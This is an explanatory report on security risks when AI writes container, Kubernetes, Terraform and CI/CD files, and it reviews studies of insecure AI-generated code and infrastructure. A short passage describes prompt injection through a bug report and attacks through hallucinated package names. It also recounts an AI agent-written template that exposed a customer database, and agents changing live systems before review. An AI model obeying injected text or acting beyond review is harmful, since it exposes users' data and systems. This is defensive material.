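# Risks of AI-generated code in container and DevOps pipelines: insecure configuration, leaked secrets, malicious code and expert review

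## How software is built and deployed, and where AI now writes the files

Most companies that run software on the internet now set up their servers with automated tools instead of by hand. Developers write text files that describe how to package a program, which machines and databases it needs, and how to test and release each new version. The tools then carry out those instructions. Developers call this approach DevOps because it combines software development with operations, the work of keeping systems running. They increasingly let AI write the files. The files tend to be short, but they contain passwords or give access to them, and they determine which parts of a system strangers can connect to.

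A bookshop might run a small web service, made up of one Python program and one database, where customers look up their orders. The bookshop keeps the source code on the hosting site GitHub in a repository, a shared folder that stores every earlier version of each file.

### From source code to a running service

The program will not run on a bare machine. It needs Python, a handful of libraries and a start command. The developer bundles these into a container image, a packaged file system and start command from which a tool such as Docker launches isolated running copies, called containers. The recipe for the image is a Dockerfile, a text file of build instructions. The bookshop's could be four lines long:

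```dockerfile
FROM python:3.13-slim
COPY . /app
RUN pip install -r /app/requirements.txt
CMD ["python", "/app/server.py"]
```

The first line builds on an existing image that includes Python. The second copies in the repository's files, the third downloads the libraries, and the last sets the command that starts the service. Each instruction adds a layer to the image, as Docker explains, and a later layer can hide a file added by an earlier one without removing it from the image.

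That matters as soon as the build needs a secret, such as a password, API key or access token, which grants access to whoever holds it. Suppose one library comes from the bookshop's private package server, which requires a token. The easy way is to put the token in a build argument or an environment variable, but Docker's *Build secrets* warns that both persist in the final image. A secret mount is safer because it makes the token available only while one instruction runs and does not leave it in the image. The build runs with the rights of whoever started it, at first the developer on a laptop. The finished program runs as root, the account with full rights inside the container, unless the Dockerfile names another user.

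The developer then pushes the image to a registry, a server that stores images, and other machines pull it from there. By default, Docker's tools look for images in Docker Hub, a public registry. Pushing an image requires a credential, and so does pulling one from a private registry. If the image went to a public registry with the token still in a layer, anybody could download the image and read the token.

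Next, a system such as Kubernetes runs the image and keeps it running across a group of machines, called a cluster. A Kubernetes manifest is a file that specifies which containers to run, and with what permissions and network access. The bookshop's manifest names the image and declares two running copies. The Kubernetes documentation calls each object created this way a "record of intent", meaning that once it exists, the system works constantly to keep the cluster in the declared state. If one copy crashes, Kubernetes starts another.

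Each copy has an identity inside the cluster, called a service account. If the manifest doesn't name an account, the copy gets the default one, which has almost no permissions in a cluster with role-based access control, according to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*. If the program needs more, the developer writes a role with the extra permission and binds it to the account. Under the principle of least privilege, a person, program or job should have only the access its task needs.

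The order service also needs the database password. Kubernetes can store it in an object called a Secret, which keeps it out of the image and the code. By default, Kubernetes stores Secrets unencrypted, according to its documentation page *Secrets*. Anyone allowed to start containers in a namespace, a named partition of the cluster, can also read every Secret in it. So anyone who can deploy the order service can also read the payment service's keys if the two share a namespace.

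A cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services supplies the database and the private network between it and the cluster. A developer could create them by clicking through the provider's website, or by using infrastructure as code, which means writing files that declare the cloud resources a tool such as Terraform should create. HashiCorp's *What is Infrastructure as Code with Terraform?* describes Terraform's language as declarative, meaning that the file describes the end state and the tool works out the steps. The "plan" command previews the changes and "apply" makes them. Terraform tracks what it has created in a state file, which also needs guarding because it can contain the database password in plain text. The tool acts under a cloud identity that can create and delete databases and networks, which is probably the most dangerous identity on the whole path.

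A CI/CD pipeline (continuous integration and continuous delivery) automatically builds, tests and deploys software whenever its code changes. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's own CI/CD service, a pipeline consists of workflows. Each workflow is an automated process defined in a YAML file, a text file of indented names and values stored in the repository with the code. According to GitHub, an event triggers the workflow. One such event is a pull request, a proposed code change that others can inspect before it is merged into the main version. The workflow's steps then run on a machine called a runner. The bookshop's workflow tests the program on every pull request. After a merge, it builds the image, pushes it to the registry, runs Terraform and applies the manifest.

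The workflow therefore handles all the credentials described earlier. Its jobs automatically get a token for acting on GitHub, and GitHub advises developers to limit that token's rights with a "permissions" setting in the file. To reach the cloud, the workflow can present a long-lived password stored in GitHub, or it can use a protocol, explained in GitHub's *OpenID Connect*, that needs no stored password. GitHub issues a signed statement of which workflow is running, the cloud provider checks it against conditions agreed in advance, and the provider returns a token that lasts only for that job. This limits how long a thief could use a copied token, whereas a copied password works until somebody revokes it.

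Workflows also use a lot of other people's code, packaged as ready-made pieces of automation called actions. According to GitHub's *Secure use reference*, a single compromised action would have access to every secret configured on the repository and might be able to change the repository as well. Anyone with write access to the repository can also read those secrets. GitHub blanks out known secrets in the logs, but it relies largely on exact matches, so a password that a workflow step has re-encoded can still appear there.

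### Why a configuration error is different

An ordinary bug makes a program behave differently than its author intended, and people often notice it because a test fails or a customer complains. Some bugs create security holes without causing visible failures, but an attacker still has to find the input that triggers them.

Now suppose the bookshop's Terraform file contains the line `publicly_accessible = true` for the database, along with a firewall rule that admits any address. Terraform, working correctly, lists both settings in its preview and then creates a database that the whole internet can reach. The order page loads as before, because the service could always reach the database, and every test passes. The password is now the only thing protecting the customers' records from the automated scans that search the internet for open databases.

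Some mistakes in these files produce an error. Kubernetes, for example, can reject a manifest with a misspelt or duplicated field. But a correctly spelt field with a dangerous value is valid, and the tool will keep enforcing it. If an administrator notices the open database and closes it by hand on the provider's website, the next Terraform run will detect that the database differs from the file and open it again, so the administrator has to correct the file itself.

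Docker's blog post *From Hallucinations to Prompt Injection* (2025) tells a story of this kind. A platform team had an AI agent generate Kubernetes templates, and a developer reviewed one and merged it. The pipeline passed and the deployment worked, but the template had also opened an internal service to the internet, which exposed a customer database. A Kubernetes template can expose a service this way, but Docker names neither the team nor the date and recommends its own products as the remedy, so the story is better taken as an illustration than as evidence.

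Some permission mistakes are similarly easier to notice than others. A role that is too narrow makes the deployment fail immediately with an error message, while one that is too broad causes no failure. Anyone, human or machine, who keeps adjusting the file until it works will therefore see an error for each missing permission but none for the unnecessary ones.

### Assistants and agents

AI enters this path through coding assistants and coding agents. A coding assistant suggests code, which a person accepts or rejects. For example, the developer types the first line of a Dockerfile and the tool proposes the rest. A coding agent edits files, runs commands and submits changes itself. An agent asked to "put the order service online" may write the Dockerfile, the manifest and the workflow, test them, revise them in response to errors, and open a pull request. One product name can cover both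 kinds of tool, as GitHub Copilot does.

A bad line suggested by an AI assistant has no effect until somebody saves and runs it, but an agent can run the line itself within a minute of writing it. The agent also needs an account to run under. On a laptop this is often the developer's own, which gives the agent any cloud credentials stored there. It can then change live systems before there is a pull request for a colleague to review.

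Coding agents opened 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, according to GitHub data reported by Rojas (2026). That was over 40 percent of the total, up from 17 percent in March. Amplifying (2026), which publishes a daily index of coding agents, found a lower share. It sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests around the start of December and found a visible agent mark on 17.8 percent. The sample excludes private repositories and misses agents that don't sign their work, which may explain much of the gap. Assistants are even harder to count because their suggestions leave fewer traces in a project's history (*Agentic Much?*, 2026).

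None of these figures is specific to deployment files, but agents do edit those files. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) examined pull requests in which five agents, including Copilot and Claude Code, had changed YAML files. Nearly all the pipeline files they changed were GitHub Actions workflows. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) looked at agents that change application code and deployment files together. Their categories include pipelines, containers and cloud provisioning, so they cover most of the bookshop's path.

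### Three routes to harm

The simplest risk is that the AI writes an insecure file without anyone intending harm. It might produce a cloud template that leaves the database open, or a workflow whose token can write to the whole repository, and the file works well enough that nobody checks it again.

Another risk is that the AI or its user exposes a secret. An assistant may write an access token directly into a Dockerfile. A developer may paste a settings file containing a live password into a chat to ask why it fails, or an agent may commit that file to the repository along with the rest of the folder. Deleting the line afterwards does not help much, because the repository keeps its old versions. The owner has to revoke the credential and issue a new one.

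The remaining route requires an attacker, who introduces malicious code through an AI tool or its suggestions. Models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone to install it. Attackers can also tamper with the AI tool itself, so that a routine update delivers their code. Another method is prompt injection, which means placing text where an AI system will read it to make the system follow the attacker's instructions. For example, an attacker can put this text in a bug report on a public repository if an AI agent reads the reports.

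In practice the routes combine. Malicious code in the bookshop's workflow can do only what the job's identity permits. If an assistant gave that job far too many permissions six months earlier, the attacker gets those permissions, along with any long-lived password stored in the repository's settings.

### What a static scanner can check

The usual first defence is a static scanner, a program that checks code or configuration against rules without running it. Scanners are fast and apply the same rules to every file. Docker's *SecretsUsedInArgOrEnv* rule, for example, flags build arguments and environment variables in a Dockerfile whose names indicate sensitive data. It will catch a variable called `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` but miss one called `DB_URL` that holds a database address with a password in it. Scanners that search the values for strings that look like credentials would be more likely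 to catch the second.

Code that arrives later is a bigger gap in what a scan covers. Workflows commonly refer to an action by a version tag such as "v3", and an attacker who gets into the action's repository can move that tag to different code. The bookshop's workflow file doesn't change, so scanning it again finds nothing new. GitHub recommends naming the action by its full commit hash, which identifies one exact version. A scanner can check that the hash is there, but it can't determine from the workflow file whether the code is malicious.

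Other settings are right in one place and wrong in another. In a Kubernetes manifest, `type: LoadBalancer` is a normal way to put the bookshop's order page on the internet. The same line on the tool that staff use to edit prices would expose that tool to the public. A general scanner rule about that line will flag both uses or neither. Unless someone at the shop has written down which services should be public, the scanner has nothing to check the file against.

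## How often AI-written application code is insecure: studies from 2021 to 2026

Most early research on AI and insecure code covered application code, the program that runs inside the container, not the files that deploy it. The bookshop's application code is the Python program that looks up orders.

One flaw comes up in nearly all of these studies. Suppose a customer types in an email address and the program pastes it into a database query:

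```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
```

A customer who types an ordinary address gets their own orders, but one who types `' OR '1'='1` makes the query's condition always true and gets everybody's. This is called SQL injection, after the language of database queries. A parameterised query prevents it by sending the address to the database separately, so that the database never treats it as part of the command. Both the vulnerable and the parameterised versions pass a test that uses ordinary addresses.

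### Two early studies

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) tested GitHub Copilot within two months of its preview release in June 2021, and found that about 40 percent of its completed programs that compiled contained the security weakness being tested for. The researchers wrote 89 short, unfinished programs, each of which stopped where an obvious continuation could introduce a known weakness. They took most of the weaknesses from MITRE's yearly list of the 25 most dangerous. They asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each program and discarded those that wouldn't compile, leaving 1,689. GitHub's static scanner CodeQL checked most of these, and the researchers checked the rest by hand.

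In the largest part of the experiment, which used 54 scenarios in C and Python, 44 percent of Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable. The share was higher in C (50 percent) than in Python (38 percent). Copilot's top-ranked suggestion, which a hurried developer would be most likely to accept, was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 scenarios.

The 40 percent figure covers only situations that Pearce and colleagues deliberately chose because a mistake was easy to make. It is often quoted as if it described everything Copilot wrote. But they looked for only one weakness in each program and gave unfinished code the benefit of the doubt, so some of the programs they passed probably had other weaknesses. They also didn't check whether the code worked.

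Pearce and colleagues asked Copilot to write code that checked whether a website's user was a moderator, and 11 of its 22 completions contained a hard-coded credential. When they repeated the request in a file that already loaded its database password from outside the code, only 1 of 22 did. They suspect that good practice in the existing code leads the model to produce more of it.

*Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a 2023 replication in which the share of Copilot's suggestions that were insecure fell from about 37 percent to 27 percent.

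Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, tested people using an assistant rather than the assistant alone. Their 47 participants, mostly university students, had up to two hours for a set of small programming tasks. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex, the model family then behind Copilot, and the rest worked without it. Everyone could search the web. The researchers graded the answers by hand, and the table shows the share of each group whose answer was fully secure.

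| Task | With the assistant (33 people) | Without it (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one permitted folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

A fifth task, in the language C, showed no clear difference.

The groups are small. Each person without the assistant counts for seven percentage points, and in the folder task exactly four people in each group gave a secure answer. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for experience and security training, the effect of the assistant had a p-value of 0.056. If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up about 6 percent of the time, which is just outside the usual 5 percent limit. In the database task, the rate of SQL injection among people without the assistant is 7 percent in the paper's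 text but 21 percent in its table, and only the second figure makes the column add up. The study suggests that the assistant did harm, but the evidence is not firm.

On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Within the assistant group, those who trusted the tool more tended to write less secure code. In the folder task, people with insecure answers gave the assistant an average trust score of 4.0, against 1.5 for people with secure ones. This doesn't prove that trust caused the mistakes, since people who know the subject may both trust the tool less and write better code. But it fits with how people worked. One participant got signing code that was missing an import and added the library named in the error message. The participant then wrote tests that only checked that the signing worked, saw them pass and submitted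 an insecure answer.

### Veracode's tests from 2025 to 2026

Codex was retired long ago. For current models, the most regularly updated figures come from Veracode, a company that sells code scanning and has repeated the same kind of test since July 2025.

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (July 2026) describes 80 tasks in which a model completes a single function. A comment replaces part of the function's body and describes what the missing code should do. Each task has at least one secure solution and one insecure one, and the instructions don't mention security. The tasks cover four kinds of flaw in four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python), with five tasks for each combination. If the result compiles, Veracode's own static scanner checks it, and the code passes if the scanner doesn't find the flaw that the task was built around.

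The eleven models in the July report passed 56 percent of the tasks on average, compared with 55 percent in the first report a year earlier. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 68 percent. Nearly all the code compiled. Models built for coding did no better than general ones (51 percent compared with 52 percent). Models that reason before answering did a bit better than those that don't (56 percent compared with 51 percent).

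In October, Veracode (2026) announced an average score of 62 percent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first place at 73 percent. The company called 68 percent the previous high, but its July report lists GPT-5 Mini at 72 percent the year before, so the record rose by only one percentage point.

The average is also a softer number than it looks. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that Veracode tested 18 models in October, so part of the rise may come from stronger models joining the list. Vonk also sets out the pass rates for each kind of flaw:

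| Flaw | What goes wrong | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | The program uses an outdated or broken method of encryption | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | A stranger's text becomes part of a database command | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | A stranger's text becomes part of a web page and runs in other visitors' browsers | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | A stranger's text goes into the log unfiltered and can forge entries | 12% | 12.6% |

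On these figures, models usually avoid two of the flaws and rarely avoid the other two. Vonk noticed that the four October categories average about 50 percent, not the 62 percent in the headline, and couldn't find an explanation in what Veracode had published with the update.

The July report's 56 percent figure is the average of the eleven models on that summer's leaderboard. Its charts for the separate flaws, however, plot models by release date going back years, and the averages printed beside them seem to cover all those models. If so, the category figures mix old and new models and will change little when a better model is released.

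Arithmetic supports this reading if the October test used the same 80 tasks. A model that scored 73 percent would have passed about 58 of them. Even if it passed all 40 tasks on cryptography and SQL injection, it would also have had to pass about 18 of the other 40, or 45 percent. Pass rates of 18 and 13 percent therefore can't describe the best current models. These models have probably improved a lot at cross-site scripting, the one weak category where Vonk records a rise, but they still fail more than a quarter of the tasks.

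Veracode has an obvious interest in the result. It both designed and scored the tests, and *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the press release for the July report, ends by recommending several Veracode products. The numbers are still worth considering, since the report explains how the tasks work and acknowledges several limits. One is that Veracode tested the models on their own. A coding agent that can read the rest of the project, run a scanner and correct its own code might do better, and many people now use the models through such agents.

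Another limit is that a scanner's finding doesn't prove that an attack would succeed. Veracode also didn't check whether the generated code did its job, so a model could in principle pass a database task by never running the query, though a manual check of a small sample found this to be extremely rare. An exploit-based benchmark would address both problems. It has the model write a whole program, runs ordinary tests to check that the program works, and then attacks it while it is running. The program passes only if it works and the attacks fail. This test is harder to pass, and a successful attack is stronger evidence of insecurity than a scanner's finding, but the benchmark covers only the attacks that somebody thought to write.

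The four flaws also differ in how much damage they do. SQL injection can expose the bookshop's whole customer database, while log injection mostly lets an attacker confuse whoever reads the logs. An average that counts them equally is a poor measure of the risk the code poses to a business.

### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

None of this shows how many flaws end up in software that people use. Researchers at Georgia Tech's SSLab have tried to count them with *Vibe Security Radar*, a public list of disclosed vulnerabilities that came from AI-written code. By March 24, 2026, the list had 78 entries, from 46,831 security advisories scanned since May 2025.

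For each advisory, the researchers' software looks for the commit (a recorded change to the code) that fixed the vulnerability. It then looks for the commit that introduced the faulty lines, using "git blame", a command that lists which commit last changed each line of a file. Next it checks that commit for traces of 40 AI tools, such as a line naming the tool as co-author or a bot's email address. Many tools add these automatically. Finally, according to the methods page of Vibe Security Radar, a language model reads the fix and assesses whether the AI-marked commit caused the vulnerability or only changed the same file.

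Several of the entries are serious. In a program called Anchorr, code attributed to Claude Code let an unprivileged user plant a script that could steal all of the program's secrets. In another, called MyTube, anyone could register as an administrator without logging in.

The 78 confirmed cases are a lower bound and not a ratio, Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. Dividing them by the 46,831 advisories gives about one in 600, but that doesn't show how often AI causes vulnerabilities. The method needs a fix as a starting point, and only 24 percent of the advisories had one. It also misses code from AI tools that don't sign their work and code whose signature a developer has removed. Zhao gave the example of OpenClaw, an AI agent program with more than 300 advisories. It appears to be largely AI-written, but the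 team could confirm only about 20 cases because most of the traces are gone.

The same problem makes the list useless for ranking tools. Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the entries, but Zhao says in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* that this is partly because they leave the clearest signatures.

The tracker's count has risen quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives 6 cases for January 2026, 15 for February and at least 35 for March, whereas Georgia Tech found about 18 across all the months tracked in 2025. The rise is more likely to come from AI tools writing much more code than from their writing worse code. More developers may also be leaving the signatures in, or more people may be looking for flaws, and the tracker can't separate these causes.

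### Why models write insecure code

The oldest explanation for insecure AI-written code is the training data. A language model learns from public code, much of which is insecure, and Pearce and colleagues stress that Copilot produced the most likely continuation of a file, not the best one. In one of their scenarios, a C program had to list the contents of a folder named by the user. All 21 valid completions let the user inject a system command, which the researchers took as a sign that much public code has the same flaw.

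Training can fix this kind of mistake, though. A parameterised query is safer than one built by joining strings, whatever the program is for, so a model can learn to write parameterised queries by default. The 83 percent figure for SQL injection suggests that models have mostly learned to do this.

Another explanation is that people don't ask for secure code. Veracode deliberately left security out of its instructions, arguing that programmers think about what the code should do and often don't realise that a request has security implications. That seems true of ordinary work, but Veracode's pass rates might be higher if the instructions included a sentence or two about security.

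Asking an assistant for secure code doesn't always produce it. One participant in Perry and colleagues' study told the assistant not to open any file outside the permitted folder, `/safedir`. The assistant added a check that the file's path began with `/safedir`. The path `/safedir/../passwords` passes this check but leads outside the folder, because the two dots mean "go up one folder". The participant accepted the code. A current model would probably account for this trick, but a person who doesn't know the trick can't tell whether it did.

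For deployment files, the most important explanation is that the model lacks information about the surrounding system. With log injection, for example, whether a function should filter text before logging it depends on where the text came from, and the text may have passed through several other functions and a database first. A model given only that one function can't trace the text to its source. Veracode calls this an architectural limitation that more training data won't solve.

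That claim is too strong. The models couldn't trace the text partly because the test gave them nothing else to read, whereas an agent working in a real repository can open the other files. The agent also doesn't always need to trace the text, since filtering everything before it reaches the log would be safe wherever the text came from. Still, following data through a large program is hard for both models and people. Vonk describes tracing one email address by hand through a small website, and was sure the log was safe only after following the address all the way through.

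Other facts aren't in any file. Veracode left flaws involving file paths out of its test because judging them requires knowing which paths are legitimate in a particular application, and a model can't work that out from a description of the function. These are the flaws that most resemble a bad deployment setting. Deciding whether the bookshop's price-editing tool should be open to the internet also requires knowledge of the particular application, so a model that scored 100 percent on Veracode's tasks could still get it wrong.

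### Whether people do any better

Veracode doesn't give a human score on its 80 tasks, so its figures can show whether models are improving but not whether using them makes software less safe. People write insecure code too, and if the average programmer scored 50 percent, a pass rate of 62 percent would be an improvement. Some studies of infrastructure templates do include a human baseline.

Asare and Nagappan (2022) tried to compare Copilot directly with human developers in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* They collected real C and C++ programs in which a developer had once introduced a vulnerability, and prompted Copilot to write code in the same situation. Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code about 33 percent of the time and the later, corrected code about 25 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human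 developers at introducing vulnerabilities.

However, the comparison favors Copilot. Every case in the collection is one where a human developer wrote insecure code, so the human failure rate is 100 percent by construction and Copilot could only equal or beat it. A fair test would also need cases where the developer wrote safe code, to see how often Copilot would have made it insecure. And in the roughly 42 percent of cases where Copilot's code matched neither version, the code may still be insecure.

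Experiments that give only some people an assistant are better evidence. The results of the one by Perry and colleagues somewhat favor working without the assistant. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* reports that in another, by Sandoval and colleagues, people writing C with an assistant produced only 10 percent more security bugs than people without one. Perry and colleagues call that result inconclusive, and it agrees with the result of their own C task. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old. For each of the four tasks in the table, at most half of the people working without AI wrote a fully secure answer, and only 3 of 14 did so for the signing task.

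More recently, CodeRabbit found 1.7 times as many issues in AI-generated code, according to *VibeGuard* (2026). That figure covers issues of every kind, not just security holes. CodeRabbit sells automated code review, so, like Veracode, it has a commercial interest in such findings.

The best current models may well write code at least as securely as people do on small, familiar tasks. But nobody has shown this with a fair comparison, and the older experiments slightly favor people.

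Even if the rate of flaws stays the same, the total number can still rise. Veracode estimates that AI writes about half of the committed code in teams that have adopted it. A team that ships twice as much code at the same rate ships twice as many flaws, usually with the same few people to look for them. Zhao points out in Georgia Tech's article that millions of developers use the same models, so the same bug turns up in unrelated projects, and an attacker who finds it once can search thousands of repositories for more copies.

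## AI-written cloud infrastructure compared with human-written

Veracode's tests of application code have no human score for comparison, but Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran the same static scanners over infrastructure-as-code files written by models and by human engineers. The models' files had about three and a half times as many scanner findings per declared cloud resource. Models probably write less secure infrastructure than the engineers in this comparison, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

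### How the comparison worked

The benchmark, GenIaC-SecBench, consists of 100 requests for cloud infrastructure. Sixty are simple tasks that involve one cloud service, and forty are larger systems with networks, permissions, data stores and monitoring. Shaw gave them to nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some ran in more than one reasoning mode, for a total of 12 configurations. The standing instructions told each model to act as a senior cloud infrastructure engineer and write production-ready code, but didn't mention security. The models produced 1,196 of a possible 1,200 files. For comparison, Shaw took 634 human-written templates from three public repositories.

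Three open-source scanners, Checkov, Trivy and KICS, then checked the resources in every file. A resource is one thing the file tells the cloud provider to create, such as a database, storage bucket or firewall rule. If the bookshop's Terraform file declares a database with `publicly_accessible = true`, a scanner with a rule against public databases reports a finding.

Trivy and KICS grade their findings by severity. They rated about 18 percent as high or critical and half as low or informational. Checkov gives severity grades only to paying customers, so its 14,017 findings have none. The same mistake can also appear three times in the findings, once from each scanner, but this affects the human files as much as the models' files.

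### Why file size matters

The main measure in the study is vulnerability density:

density = scanner findings ÷ declared resources

The name is a little misleading because most of the findings are not proven vulnerabilities. Density also changes with file size, even though dividing by the number of resources accounts for larger files having more chances to break a rule. Human-written files with a single resource averaged 4.51 findings per resource, compared with 1.10 for those with twenty or more.

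Suppose that a model and a person are equally careful, and that both match these human averages. The model writes a file with one resource and the person writes a file with twenty:

| Author | Resources | Findings | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Person | 20 | 22 | 1.1 |

The two files differ only in length, so it is wrong to conclude that either the model or the person did worse. That difference alone makes the model look four times worse by density of findings and the person look about five times worse by number of findings.

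The way Terraform splits configuration into resources probably explains part of this. For example, the setting that blocks public access to a storage bucket can be a separate resource. A file that defines only the bucket breaks the rule about public access. Adding the separate resource removes that finding and increases the resource count, and both changes lower the number of findings per resource.

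Shaw therefore compared models and people only within groups of similarly sized files.

| Resources in the file | Models' density as a multiple of the human density |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 3–5 | 2.3 |
| 6–10 | 1.8 |
| 11–20 | 2.3 |
| 20 or more | 1.4 (not statistically significant) |

All 12 configurations averaged between 3.21 and 3.87 times the human density across the size groups. The models came from six companies, and some were small enough to run on a laptop, so this narrow range suggests that switching to another model wouldn't help much.

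Five of the six groups have a ratio of 2.4 or less, so the overall figure is above 3 only because the smallest files count heavily in it. Shaw argues that this is a problem for code review, because the gap is largest in the short files that reviewers are most likely to approve without close scrutiny. A five-line bucket definition, for example, looks obviously right.

### How well the gap holds up

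The figure of 4.9 for single-resource files may be too high, because the software that counts resources works poorly on some file formats. It found an average of 0.9 resources in the models' files for CloudFormation, Amazon's equivalent of Terraform, and 1.15 in their Kubernetes files, and Shaw warns that such counts are too low. If the software counts a file with ten resources as having one, it puts the file in the single-resource group with ten times its true density. At least 43 of the 999 files in the size-matched comparison must be CloudFormation or Kubernetes files, even if the comparison includes every file for Terraform and Microsoft's Azure.

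Comparing only the Terraform files is a rougher but safer check. The models' files averaged 4.60 findings per resource and the human ones 2.75, a ratio of about 1.7. The models' files were about ten times as long, which should have lowered their density, so a like-for-like ratio for Terraform would probably be higher than 1.7, though these figures don't show how much higher.

The requests themselves are a bigger problem. By Shaw's own count, 52 of the 100 asked for something insecure, such as a virtual machine with a public address and an open port for remote login, so a model that followed the request got a finding for it. These 52 requests produced 73 percent of all findings on the simple tasks. Another 33 asked for something protective, such as a private bucket, and only 15 described what the system should do and left security to the model.

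The first version of the paper described all the requests as being of this last, neutral kind. An outside researcher noticed the mistake while auditing the released data. Shaw corrected the paper and published the auditor's classification next to the original. The two classifications match on 75 of the 100 requests.

| Kind of request | Gap by Shaw's classification | Gap by the auditor's |
|---|---|---|
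| Asks for something insecure | 3.72 times | 3.73 times |
| Asks for something protective | 2.39 times | 3.38 times |
| Describes only the function | 4.01 times | 2.50 times |

Without the insecure requests, every configuration still has at least 2.4 times the human density under either classification, so following those requests can't be the whole explanation. But evidence is limited for neutral requests, such as a developer asking for "a database for the order service" without mentioning security. The neutral group has 149 files by one count and 103 by the other, spread over 12 configurations, and the estimate is 4.01 or 2.50 depending on who sorted the requests. Shaw declines to draw a conclusion about what models do by default, which seems right.

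The human-written sample has weaknesses too. It comes from only three repositories, and many of the templates are tidy published examples, which may be safer or less safe than what companies actually run. Their authors were also working on different tasks. A file with one firewall rule and a file with one storage bucket both count as single-resource, but the scanners may have far more rules for one than for the other. A better experiment would have engineers write files for the same 100 requests, which Shaw lists as future work.

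### Whether more reasoning helps

Shaw also ran Claude Opus 4.6 in three modes: normally, with an added instruction to think step by step, and with extended thinking, a paid setting in which the model works through a problem before it answers. All three modes got the same requests, so what the requests asked for matters less in this comparison.

On the simple tasks, extended thinking lowered the density by 13 percent compared with the normal mode. The instruction to think step by step lowered it by about 1 percent, which is indistinguishable from no effect. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning effort improved by 10 percent, but that could easily be due to chance.

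The 13 percent improvement is also uncertain. Shaw ran 66 pairwise comparisons between configurations, and none of the differences among the three Claude modes remained significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons. Extended thinking also required a different setting for how randomly the model picks its words, which may itself have affected the results. Even if the improvement is real, it would only reduce the gap from 3.5 to about 3.

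The model used little of the extra reasoning it was allowed. On a typical simple task, it used 29 tokens (pieces of words) for reasoning and 886 for the whole answer. It may be recalling Terraform files instead of working them out. If so, forcing it to reason for longer might have more effect, but this experiment can't show that.

### Valid Terraform is often insecure

Between 27 and 35 percent of the files from the leading models in GenIaC-SecBench were valid, meaning they followed the format's rules and used settings that exist. Shaw therefore scanned many files that the cloud tools would have refused. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) scanned only valid files. It had no human-written files for comparison, but it varied how much information about security the request included.

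The researchers tested seven models on 17 tasks for Amazon's cloud, all involving storage buckets, encryption keys or private networks. Each model wrote 510 files. A file passed Checkov only if it broke none of its rules, and it passed Trivy if it had no finding of medium severity or worse.

Validity was a poor guide to security. The bookshop's open database, for example, is valid Terraform. WizardCoder-33B, a small open model, wrote valid Terraform 78 percent of the time, and none of those 397 files passed Checkov. GPT-5.4 had the highest share of valid files, at 85 percent, but only about 2 of its 435 valid files passed.

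The requests had three levels of security detail. Level one didn't mention security. Level two added general advice, such as encrypting data and blocking public access. Level three listed the scanners' rules by identifier, with the settings that would satisfy them. The table shows how many files passed.

| Model | Scanner | Level one | Level two | Level three | Valid files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
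| Claude Opus 4 | Trivy | 4 | 102 | 124 | 134 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Checkov | 0 | 4 | 31 | 134 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Trivy | 5 | 78 | 84 | 106 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Checkov | 0 | 0 | 2 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | Trivy | 2 | 51 | 24 | 141 |
| GPT-5.4 | Checkov | 0 | 0 | 2 | 141 |

Level-one requests are closest to what a busy developer types, and almost every file they produced had at least one finding that Trivy grades as medium or worse. Adding a little general advice to the request greatly improved the results for Claude and Gemini. This is the most useful result in the study, because anyone can add a few sentences to a request. The advice didn't help the four small open models, whose pass rates stayed near zero on both scanners whatever the request said.

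Claude Opus 4's 124 passes at level three are less impressive than they look because the request listed the rules that the scanners would apply. The passes show that the model can follow a detailed checklist, but a developer who could write that checklist would already know most of what the file needed.

GPT-5.4 passed 24 times with the checklist, down from 51 with general advice. (The paper gives its total at level three as 146 in some places and 141 in others, which makes little difference.) According to Vargas and colleagues, the detailed request led the model to build more elaborate setups, such as activity logs with their own encryption keys. Trivy couldn't resolve the references between the parts of these setups, so it marked the files down. Some of the drop may therefore reflect the scanner's limits rather than new security flaws. GPT-5.4 passed 20 times out of 24 on three simple storage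 tasks but failed nearly everything that involved encryption keys or networks.

### Why so few files pass Checkov

The score of 31 out of 134 comes from an all-or-nothing test, so it can be low even when files satisfy most of the rules. A file with an independent 75 percent chance of satisfying each of ten rules will satisfy all ten only about 6 percent of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06). In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in CloudFormation files from older models. The files satisfied 75 percent of the individual Checkov rules, but only 8 percent of them satisfied every rule that applied.

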